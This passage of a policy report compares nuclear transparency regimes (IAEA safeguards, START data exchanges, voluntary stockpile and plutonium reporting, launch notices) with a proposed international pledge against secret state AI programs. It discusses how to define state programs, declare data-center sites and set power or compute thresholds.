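Finally, states declare their approved plans for the next ten years. Ruritania first plans a power station with three reactors, then cuts it to two. If it later built four, the IAEA would know that something had changed. Ten years is far too long for AI, where even a two-year plan may become outdated, but governments and companies have to arrange electricity for a large data center well in advance.

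The protocol lets inspectors visit declared locations to settle questions, usually with 24 hours' notice. Nuclear-weapon states choose which of its measures they accept, and the United States added an exclusion for anything with direct national security significance. An AI pledge with the same exclusion would be of little use, because a government would treat a secret AI program as a national security matter.

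For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only for the declared material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure of the combined system, whereas the older agreements alone had repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This is encouraging, although the record would not include failures that nobody discovered.

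Iran has since shown that the system can fail even when nobody deceives the inspectors. It stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors stopped all verification there when Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, according to a later IAEA report (2025). Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, or about ten significant quantities. By late June 2026 it had still not told the IAEA how much survived or where it was, according to *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that an interim peace accord entitled inspectors to return, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in. When inspectors return, they must first find out whether their seals are intact and whether anything is missing, because records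 made before a long gap are a poor guide to the current stock.

### Missile data under START and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union declared their long-range nuclear forces directly to each other, not through an international body. Baker notes that under some early treaties they simply watched each other's weapons by satellite and, presumably, with spies. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) went much further, requiring each side to report the number, type and location of its missiles, bombers and launchers, update the figures every six months and notify the other of changes in between. The two governments separately agreed to exchange precise coordinates and site diagrams, which neither could publish without the other's consent.

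New START, which took effect in 2011, kept this division. The public could see totals, while the coordinates and the identifying numbers of individual missiles stayed confidential. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. By early 2023 the two governments had sent each other more than 25,000 notifications. In the last full exchange, for 1 September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420, against a limit of 1,550.

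The system then broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. Russia did not provide the data due that March, and the United States withheld its own in response. It published its totals in May but stopped sending most notifications in June.

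Without the data, the US State Department could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024. It reported in January 2025 that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number. Satellite images show how many missile silos there are, but not how many warheads are on each missile.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, there was no dialogue at all, according to a source in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should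 Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). In November, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but this statement of intent does not restore the treaty's exchange of data.

Baker concludes from this history that if two superpowers could tell each other where their nuclear bases were, states could probably bring themselves to disclose data centers. This seems broadly right, but each superpower also had submarines hidden at sea, so it could reveal every silo and still be able to retaliate. A state that declares all its large data centers has no equivalent reserve, and a data center is much easier to destroy than a silo.

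### Warhead totals

Some governments have published the size of their nuclear stockpiles without any treaty requiring it. In May 2010 the United States announced that it had 5,113 warheads as of September 2009. In October 2021 it reported 3,750 for September 2020, and in July 2024 it reported 3,748 for September 2023. These totals exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, which numbered about 2,000 in 2024. The United States does not appear to have published a total since.

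These announcements have no fixed schedule. The first Trump administration refused to release the figures for 2018 and 2019. The Biden administration published them in 2021, then released no more until 2024. In 2021, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads and stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile. A government can stop publishing a voluntary figure without breaking any promise. It is most likely to do so when the number starts to rise, which is when other governments would most like to know it.

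Nobody verifies the totals either, but they still have some value. A government can publish a single number without revealing any locations, so it gives up little secrecy, and foreign analysts can test their own estimates against the number. A false total would also be awkward to maintain for years across budgets, parliamentary hearings and changes of government, at least in a democracy.

### Civil plutonium

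Nine states agreed in 1997 to publish yearly figures for their civilian plutonium: Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Under guidelines known as INFCIRC/549, each states how much separated plutonium it holds and estimates how much more is in used reactor fuel. They send the figures to the IAEA, which circulates them but does not vouch for them. All nine use the same form, which makes their figures much easier to compare than one-off announcements. The form divides the separated plutonium according to whether it is in storage, in a fuel factory, in finished fuel or somewhere else.

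China's last known statement was for the end of 2016, when it reported 40.9 kg of plutonium, a small amount equal to about five significant quantities. It does not seem to have filed another or explained why it stopped. China has since been building reprocessing plants and two fast reactors that could produce plutonium well suited to weapons, so the missing statements have attracted more attention than the earlier figures did. The guidelines are voluntary, so other governments can do little except ask China to resume reporting.

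Japan's statements for 2011 and 2012 left out 640 kg of plutonium in fresh fuel that an operator had loaded into an idle reactor and then removed before the reactor restarted. Japanese officials argued that fuel inside a reactor did not count as unused. The omission seems to have come from an honest reading of the form, yet it involved 80 significant quantities. A national total of AI chips could easily leave out chips that a company has bought but not yet installed in a similar way.

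### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan agreed in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. To make the promise workable, each gives the other a list with the latitude and longitude of its reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories and stores of radioactive material. They have exchanged these lists every 1 January since 1992, through nuclear tests, a war in Kargil and several military crises. The 35th exchange, in January 2026, came less than eight months after the two countries fought for four days.

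The exchange of lists has been the most regular practice described here, perhaps because it requires so little. The lists are confidential, contain no quantities and lead to no inspections. They may also be incomplete, since each side reportedly left out an enrichment plant in the first exchange.

The agreement also gives both governments a selfish reason to be honest. Each promises not to bomb the sites the other lists, while an attack on an unlisted site would be easier to excuse as a mistake. AI declarations carry no such reward, and states also have a reason not to declare, since, as Karl Mueller points out, hiding a facility can protect it from preventive attack. A mutual promise not to attack or sabotage declared data centers would partly correct this, but only for a state that believed the promise.

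### Notices of missile launches

Because a missile test can look like the start of a war, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in May 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Each notification states the planned date, launch area and impact area, and goes through dedicated centers in the two capitals. The agreement has no expiry date, and when Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep to the 1988 agreement.

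The Hague Code of Conduct spread the idea more widely in 2002. The more than 140 states that have joined promise to give notice of launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, and to declare each year their missile policy and the number and general type of missiles they launched. Many have filed these declarations late or not at all. China, Iran and North Korea have never joined, though China did warn the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

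States have kept giving these launch notices even when they agreed on little else. A notice avoids a dangerous misunderstanding and reveals almost nothing, because other countries' sensors would detect a large launch anyway. Rivals might never detect a training run, however, so a government that gave notice of one would be telling them something new and would probably be more reluctant to do it.

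### Matching the nuclear practices to AI

Between them, these practices offer a model for most of what an AI declaration would contain.

| Nuclear practice | AI item it could serve |
|---|---|
| Design information | New data centers, declared when a government or company decides to build |
| Material accounts | Chip holdings, with deliveries, transfers and disposals between counts |
| Additional Protocol | State-backed research, every building on a campus, and plans for expansion |
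| START data exchanges | Exact site coordinates in confidence, with totals for the public |
| Warhead totals | One national figure for computing capacity |
| Civil plutonium statements | A yearly public form that all states fill in the same way |
| India–Pakistan lists | A bare list of sites, tied to a promise not to attack them |
| Launch notices | Advance notice of large training runs |

None of them covers spending, and they deal with the civilian agency only in so far as somebody has to sign the forms.

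The main difference is that nuclear material is physical and scarce, whereas anyone with access to an AI model can copy it. Making 8 kg of plutonium takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and if someone removes it, the store is 8 kg short. A trained model is a file, and one with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary drive. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so no account would show a loss. Inspectors could tell from physical traces in North Korea's plutonium that its declared history was false, but a copied model carries no such traces.

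Nuclear accounting therefore suits chips far better than models. Advanced chips are hard to make, only a few companies produce them, and staff can count them like fuel assemblies. A government that copied a model would still need a great many chips to train it further or run it for many users, but far fewer to run a single copy. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the two-terabyte model, or 13 if its developers compressed it to one byte per parameter. Scher and colleagues, who propose the strictest controls, would still allow clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

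## Which AI work the pledge would cover

A pledge to run no secret AI program covers only what its scope clause defines as a program. Suppose a private contractor owns the fictional state's smallest site, with 30,000 H100-equivalents, and trains models there for the defense ministry under a classified contract. If the clause covers only programs that the government owns, the state can leave this work out of its declaration without breaking the pledge, and an inspector could check every entry and find no mistake.

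A clause can also fail by letting the government decide whether it applies. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes that governments notify their legislatures about some military operations that use autonomous systems. The duty begins when the government determines that an operation meets the criteria, so a government can avoid it by never making that determination. By the paper's own account, nothing in the notification rule can close this gap. An AI pledge would have the same gap if it covered "programs the government considers to be frontier AI". A test based on the number of chips or the existence of a signed contract would be harder to dispute.

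### Four tests for a state program

A government can own a developer, pay for its work, decide what it builds or get the result before anyone else. Each could serve as the test for a state program, but in four plausible cases the result depends on which test is used.

| Case | Ownership | Funding | Direction | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A national laboratory's own model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if the laboratory publishes it |
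| A classified contract with a private lab | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| A private lab's unreleased model, offered first to the military | No | No | No | Yes |
| A state-owned firm training a model abroad | Yes | Not if it uses its own revenue | Not if its managers decide | Not if it sells to everyone |

Ownership is the easiest criterion to check, because company registers usually show who owns a firm. It also covers state-owned firms abroad, which a declaration limited to the state's own territory would miss. But a government can control a company without owning much of it. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed entity bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes that the US Defense Production Act may let the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control who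 gets computing resources. This could resemble a nationalized AI project without the government buying any shares, though it is unclear how far these powers go in practice.

A funding test would cover the classified contract, but it needs a lower limit. In 2025 the US Defense Department made awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Patell and Guest, *Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026). If any payment counted, everything these companies build would become a state program. Yet at the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, $200 million would buy 6,400 chips, enough to perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, or five times their estimate for DeepSeek-R1. It seems better to base the test on what the money pays for. A payment towards a large training run would count, but a subscription to a finished model would not. It would still be unclear whether cheap land and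 electricity from the state counted.

Rivals probably care most about whether the state directs the work, but this is hard to observe, since an official can give an instruction by telephone. A broad definition of direction would also include ordinary regulation, because a government that can block dangerous models has some say over every developer in the country. The test should therefore cover only instructions to a particular developer. Even then, a rival may not believe that a company acts independently. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, which found that they consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power.

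Only the access test covers a lab that finances a model itself, chooses to build it and then offers it first to the military. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list as an open research question which dangerous capabilities a government would want to control alone. Until someone answers it, nobody can say how common such arrangements will become. The test applies only once there is a model to use, so the training run may be over before the state has anything to declare. It would also cover government safety testers, who often see models before release, unless the clause exempts them.

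No single test covers all four cases, so a program should count if it meets any one of the tests. The Additional Protocol's wording on state-backed research comes close to this, but it could miss a model that a company financed itself and later offered to the military. Accepting any one test would also cover some harmless work, but a threshold on the size of training runs would exclude most of it.

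### Secret development and classified use

A pledge could forbid a government to develop frontier models in secret but still let it use openly declared models for secret work. Governments would probably refuse a pledge that forbade both. According to a footnote in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Anthropic announced in November 2024 that it had deployed its model Claude in a Top Secret environment to help the US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluate risks. The public already knew about the model, and only the work was classified.

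An intelligence agency that described how it uses a model would reveal what it is looking for and perhaps what it already knows. Declaring a training run would reveal much less. A ban on classified use would also be nearly impossible to check, because running a model takes so few chips.

The United States already publishes the location, size and speed of El Capitan, one of its most sensitive computers, but keeps the machine's nuclear weapons simulations secret. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly equal to an H100 at 16-bit precision, so it has more capacity than the fictional state's smallest site.

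Further training can blur the line between using a model and developing one. Suppose an agency trains a declared model on secret documents, using 1,000 H100-equivalents for a day. At 40% utilization that is about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the DeepSeek-R1 figure, and most people would call it use. But if the agency did the same every day for four months, it would reach the full figure. A clause should therefore add up the compute from successive training runs on the same model.

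A state could also secretly use a declared model to design a better one. The pledge would not stop the design work, but the state would have to declare the new model's training run if the run was large enough.

### Telling civilian and military AI apart

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look alike, so inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using a model to tell them apart. AI is also used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that this access would expose secrets far beyond the subject of the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect states to keep their military assets hidden and compete.

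Vaynman and Volpe therefore think an "IAEA for AI" would fail. Civilian and military nuclear work can look alike too, but an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks, ships or aircraft, so states could accept inspections. They also warn that the visible commercial side of AI could serve as cover for military work.

One proposed remedy is to make military AI look different from civilian AI. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military AI to run on separate hardware or isolated networks, or to carry digital watermarks that identify it as military. Its proponents cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space agencies kept liquid-fueled rockets, which could carry heavier loads,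 above ground.

That precedent may not apply well to AI. Missile forces had their own reasons to move underground, whereas armed forces today want the best commercial models, and a separate military line could cost more and fall behind. A state with a secret program could also leave out the watermark.

A declaration could instead cover all large-scale computing, whatever its purpose. Nobody would need to know the owner's intentions, which are decisive under the chemical treaty's general purpose criterion. A military site would comply as long as the state declared it. The state could report a national total without disclosing its algorithms or how much of the computing its armed forces use.

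This removes the need to tell civilian from military AI, but a list of sites would show a rival where the armed forces keep their chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspecting sites or tracking their computing may be much harder if AI data centers are part of military installations, because sensitive information could leak. It suggests keeping AI data centers apart from military installations. It also suggests separating AI from other computing, because power readings for a whole data center mean little if other power-hungry work goes on there. A state that followed this advice could let inspectors in later at less risk to its other secrets.

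The declaration would also not show what the chips are doing, since a commercial data center on the list could still train a military model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices attached to chips that could block certain uses, though Patell and Guest report that the technology may take several years to develop. *International Security Applications* also suggests that many states may be satisfied that their intelligence services can find the relevant military facilities. That confidence would be misplaced for risky military uses that need no conspicuous building. But not knowing how the chips are used seems tolerable for a pledge about hidden development, because frontier training needs a large site, and a rival that knew every site would know the maximum amount of training the state could be doing.

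### Where existing rules stop

The EU's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission of their largest models, but it exempts the work where this pledge would matter most. *Article 2 Scope* currently excludes AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by companies or ministries. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that trained a model solely for a defense ministry could therefore probably finish it without telling the Commission. If the company also sold the model to the public, the Act would apply to those sales but not to the military use.

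The reasons for the exclusion are partly constitutional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* cites the EU treaty article that leaves national security to the member states, and the special character of defense policy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July 2026 amendments, left the exclusion in place.

An AI pledge should not copy the AI Act's national security exception. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. A government could exploit that uncertainty by labeling a police or border-control program as national security.

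Talks at the United Nations have a similar limit. A draft resolution on AI would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military uses. A UN committee approved the draft on 25 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

Military AI has its own series of summits, but they deal with how militaries should use AI. In February 2026, officials from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, to consider a non-binding declaration of 20 points, including human oversight of AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not sign it, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). An adviser to the process said in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that some governments were uneasy about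 endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. China promised to "maintain policy transparency" in a statement that appears in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. A state could keep that promise by publishing its principles without naming any program.

### Proposals for openness about military AI

Several proposals from 2026 would go further. Patell and Guest's proposal concerns Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's security rules for its most sensitive technology. The defense secretary can "waive" normal reporting for such a program, so that only a few senior members and staff of certain congressional committees learn about it. They suggest ending this option for programs that grow out of AI. They worry that rivals might attack the United States to stop it from gaining overwhelming power, and more oversight could reassure those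 rivals. But they admit that the change could also lead rivals to think new AI-derived weapons are on the way. An AI pledge carries a similar risk, though a smaller one if it treats military and civilian computing alike.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) want states to monitor the computing that goes into military AI specifically. They think this would burden civilian innovation less than controls on all AI. They also expect the amount of computing to track risk more closely in military systems, but call this a hypothesis that still needs testing.

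Fujimoto and Benz's definition covers systems that military institutions develop, operate or use. It would include a commercial chatbot as soon as an army used it, but could miss a frontier model at a national laboratory under a civilian energy department. Monitoring only military computing would also require inspectors to distinguish it from civilian computing, which Vaynman and Volpe think inspectors cannot do safely. Fujimoto and Benz accept that getting all the leading military powers to be more open looks almost impossible at present.

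*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), more modestly recommends US-China talks on AI in nuclear operations and conventional weapons, including what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship hits another country's vessel. Such talks could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but they would not require either side to reveal what it is building.

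States could reveal more by exchanging the results of tests on their models, an older idea that Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) suggested in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*. Test results show a model's capabilities, with less risk of revealing how its developers built it. But they give only a partial picture, and a state can share results only for models it admits to having.

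### A sample scope clause

A clause that combines the four tests might read as follows:

The pledge would cover any AI model whose training takes more computing than the agreed threshold, counting successive training runs on the same model together. Work on such a model would be a state program if a public body does the work itself, owns at least a quarter of the developer, pays for any of the training, or tells the developer what to train. Laws that apply to all developers would not count as telling a developer what to train. The work would also be a state program if a public body has arranged to use the model at least 30 days before the public can, or when the public cannot use it at all, though safety testing would not count as use. These rules would apply to military and intelligence bodies, to classified work, to work in other countries and to work shared with another government. The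 state would attach a list of all its state programs, declare that it has no others, and promise to add any new one before its training begins. Public bodies could use listed models, and models on sale to the public, for classified purposes without saying how.

The quarter share and the 30 days are starting points for negotiation. A 1% stake with a seat on the board would not meet the ownership test, but the program would still count if that board member told the company what to train. The third paragraph refers to arrangements for access because a contract usually exists before the model does. If a lab offered its model to the military only after training it, the state would have to add the program when it accepted the offer. The fifth paragraph would need an exception for this.

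The pledge would make no exception for national security. Private programs that meet none of the tests would stay off the list of state programs, but their chips and sites would still appear elsewhere in the declaration. If the fictional state declared its 30,000-chip site but no program there, a rival would at least know which site to ask about.

The "no other program" sentence works like the IAEA's "Nothing to declare" form, and it cannot prove that nothing is missing. Patell and Guest think that ruling out unknown AI systems might require others to track large amounts of computing inside the country. The sentence is also only as reliable as its signatory's knowledge. Harry Truman did not receive a full briefing on the Manhattan Project until after he became president, and a minister today might not know about a waived program. The signatory would need access to every classified program,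 or written confirmation from each agency that runs one.

Governments also need to know what their companies are doing. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that AI developers report their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks to their own government, and that the law protect employees who speak up. Without such reports, a company could train a dangerous model before any official knew it existed, and the government could mistakenly omit the company's chips from its declaration.

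## Declaring data-center sites

A list of sites is the natural first item in an AI declaration, because outsiders can observe a large building more easily than a chip or a training run. The entry for the fictional state's largest site might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates, with a map of every building |
| Owner, operator and users | A property company; a cloud firm; an AI developer and the health ministry |
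| Power capacity | 225 MW in total, including 161 MW for computing equipment |
| Computing capacity | 150,000 H100-equivalents on 1 January |
| Network links | Fiber to the second-largest site, 500 gigabytes per second |
| Construction stage | Two buildings in operation; a third has a roof but no cooling equipment |
| Planned growth | 300 MW and 400,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2028 |

The entry needs to name a site's users as well as its owner because they often differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 site and Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that the arrangement at a given site is often secret. If a defense ministry rented half of a commercial site, an entry that named only the owner would leave out the state program there.

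Declarations should include planned growth because sites expand quickly. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and a site that grew at that pace would more than triple its capacity between two yearly declarations. The plan should give both power and computing capacity, because capacity can grow much faster than power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that by the third quarter of 2028, one Nebraska site's power for computing equipment will increase by two-thirds, from 237 MW to 395 MW, while its computing capacity will increase by a factor of about 4.5, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents.

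Plans made in good faith also change. For example, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. A state that falls short of its plan should have to update the entry, but the shortfall shouldn't count as a breach.

### Reporting rules that already exist

The European Union already collects many of these facts, though its purpose is to measure energy efficiency. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report every year on any data center with at least 500 kW of IT power (the power for the computing equipment alone). At the fictional state's efficiency, 500 kW is enough for fewer than 500 H100-equivalents. Operators report the data center's owner and operator, the month it opened, its floor area, its energy use, its network bandwidth and the capacity of its servers. They give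 its location only by local administrative unit, usually a municipality.

An AI declaration should not copy the whole EU form. The EU measures server capacity with a benchmark for ordinary processors, which is a poor guide to the capacity of AI chips. A rival state would also want a site's IT power on a fixed date, but if the power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. A site that went from 45 MW to 225 MW on 1 July would report about 135 MW.

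The European Commission and the government concerned can see individual sites' entries but must keep them confidential. The public sees national and EU totals and the number of sites in each size band. The top band covers everything above 10 MW, so it would include all three of the fictional state's sites. According to Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand*, the Commission is also working on a label that large sites would have to make public, but it concerns sustainability matters such as water and clean energy.

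The EU scheme exempts data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection, according to the trade association EUDCA. A purely military site would therefore not appear in the database, though one that also had commercial customers would have to report. This means the database could not support a pledge about secret state programs, even if the Commission opened it to other governments.

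The United States briefly had a rule aimed at AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies and other organizations to report any large computing cluster, including its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second within a single data center with fast internal connections. Reaching it would take about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. But the order did not specify a precision, and an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so 51,000 chips would have been enough if 8-bit operations counted. Under either reading, the rule would have covered the fictional state's two larger sites but not its smallest.

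*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argued that the threshold was probably too high to track computing capacity effectively, and that reports would need checks such as inspections. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the permanent reporting rule. The order did not explicitly exempt defense contractors, but it also did not clearly cover the government's own computers.

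A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would require much more public disclosure. It would cover any data center with a power demand of 25 MW or more, whether or not it is used for AI, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Operators would submit estimates of electricity use, water use and backup power at least 180 days before a site opened, then file yearly reports, which federal agencies would publish. Knowingly failing to report could cost up to $100,000 a day.

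The bill would not require companies to report information about chips. Its deadline has the same weakness as the IAEA's old 180-day rule, because a company could nearly finish a site before disclosing it. King & Spalding's summary mentions no exemption for government or defense sites, but also no provision that clearly covers them. The law firm thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form during this Congress.

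Warner's bill would also void contract clauses that prevent the required disclosures. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before revealing who is behind a project. Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills to stop state agencies and local governments from signing such agreements, with limited success, according to MLex's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*. A government that planned to declare its sites would need to override these agreements first, because they might bind its own officials to withhold facts that the declaration requires.

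### Megawatts, H100-equivalents or operations per second

These rules show two ways to set a threshold: by power or by computing capacity. Power is the easier one to see from outside. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images, measures their fans and estimates how much heat they can remove. From this it works out the IT power:

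IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its power-capacity estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. So if states had to declare sites above 25 MW, a rival that saw an undeclared building with cooling for 100 MW would have good grounds to ask about it.

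The rule would have to specify whether its threshold applies to total facility power or only to IT power. Cooling and other overheads add roughly 20% to 40% to IT power. With a 40% overhead, the fictional state's sites of 225, 180 and 45 MW have 161, 129 and 32 MW of IT power. A 40 MW threshold would therefore cover the smallest site if it applied to total power, but not if it applied to IT power. The rule should also use capacity rather than average consumption, which is typically only 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI.

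H100-equivalents and operations per second both measure computing capacity, and one converts into the other. A threshold in operations per second doesn't depend on one company's product, but most readers would find 100,000 H100-equivalents easier to picture than 10^20 operations per second. Both units need a stated numerical precision. Computing capacity can't be seen from outside a data center, because two similar buildings can contain very different chips.

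The same number of megawatts supports more computing every year, which is a drawback of using power as a measure. The 1.5 kW assumed for each of the fictional state's H100-equivalents is reasonable for actual H100s, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* puts a data center with 5,000 of them at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. But it is high for the newer chips that now make up much of the world's stock. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported an estimate that more than 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.7 kW each.

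Individual sites vary even more in computing capacity per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Chinese site uses 170 MW of IT power for 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times that capacity on about 946 MW. The main reason is the chips, since Nvidia's B200 performs like 2.5 H100s and Huawei's Ascend 910C like 0.76. The next table applies each site's efficiency to the fictional state's smallest site, which has 32 MW of IT power.

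| Site | IT power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents that would fit in the 45 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 2.1 kW | 15,000 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 1.2 kW | 27,000 |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | 0.83 kW | 39,000 |
| Google Omaha, 2028 (projected) | 0.44 kW | 74,000 |

A rival that knew only a site's power capacity could be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of five. The two measures can also rank sites differently. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity in the world, but Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more power, at about 1,037 MW.

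Suppose the fictional state replaces its chips with ones that need half as much electricity for the same work, or 0.75 kW per H100-equivalent. If it keeps its computing capacity constant, its sites need only 112.5, 90 and 22.5 MW, and the smallest drops below Warner's 25 MW threshold. If it instead keeps using all its power, the sites hold 300,000, 240,000 and 60,000 H100-equivalents, and its power figures don't change.

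A power threshold for declaring data centers could become outdated fairly soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* cites an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or doubles about every 18 months. At that rate, a 25 MW threshold would have to fall to about 10 MW after two years to keep covering the same computing capacity.

A threshold based on power alone would also cover too much. In 2024 more than 80% of data-center power went to work other than AI, and some of the sites run classified government networks. It therefore seems best to combine the two measures. A state could declare every site with at least 5,000 H100-equivalents or at least 10 MW of IT power. A site that met the power test but had no AI chips would need only a short entry saying so, like the IAEA's "Nothing to declare" form. Rivals could check the power test from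 outside, and the computing test would still apply as chips became more efficient.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* considers 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents as possible thresholds for monitoring, but concludes that nobody can yet settle which threshold is right. A government might also object to listing a classified network site, even in one line.

### Whether a list of sites is a list of targets

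The main objection to declaring sites is that an enemy could use the list to attack them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. The fictional state would be especially exposed, because an attacker who knew the coordinates of its two largest sites could target 90% of its computing capacity.

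Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives reasons both to hide sites and to reveal them. Concealing sites, like hardening buildings and keeping spare capacity, is a way to make an attack look unlikely to succeed. These measures do not depend on the attacker believing a threat of retaliation. However, they can be expensive, and protecting some parts of an AI industry may achieve little if the attacker can choose a less protected part. A cyberattack or an assassination might not require a site's coordinates.

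Mueller argues for openness on the grounds that a government deciding whether to strike compares war with what it expects if it waits. Japan's decision in 1941 shows that a desperate government may choose a disastrous war. Chinese leaders might be similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. Transparency could allay some of their suspicions and make waiting look safer. Mueller accepts that openness may reduce a rival's hostility but also tends to improve its ability to attack.

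Which effect is larger probably depends on the rival's motive. If the rival is considering a strike because it suspects a hidden program, a credible list could remove that reason. If it has already decided to destroy a program it knows about, the list can only help it do so.

Baker's comparison with the superpowers' nuclear bases suggests that states have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all states also told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were. Baker calls such concerns "manageable", meaning that at least one nuclear agreement faced an equal or greater difficulty and states still adopted it and made it work.

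But the nuclear agreements had a safeguard that would not work for AI. START allowed either side to suspend nearly all of its verification measures in a crisis so that it could disperse its nuclear forces. A state cannot move a data center away from its declared site as it can a mobile missile launcher. Baker also thought in 2023 that governments would accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a lower priority. The gap in priority has probably narrowed since.

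Another reply to the objection is that rivals can already see large sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI publishes the names and locations of dozens of AI data centers, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a satellite-based model to companies. Intelligence services presumably know more. The fictional state would therefore reveal very little by listing its 225 MW and 180 MW sites.

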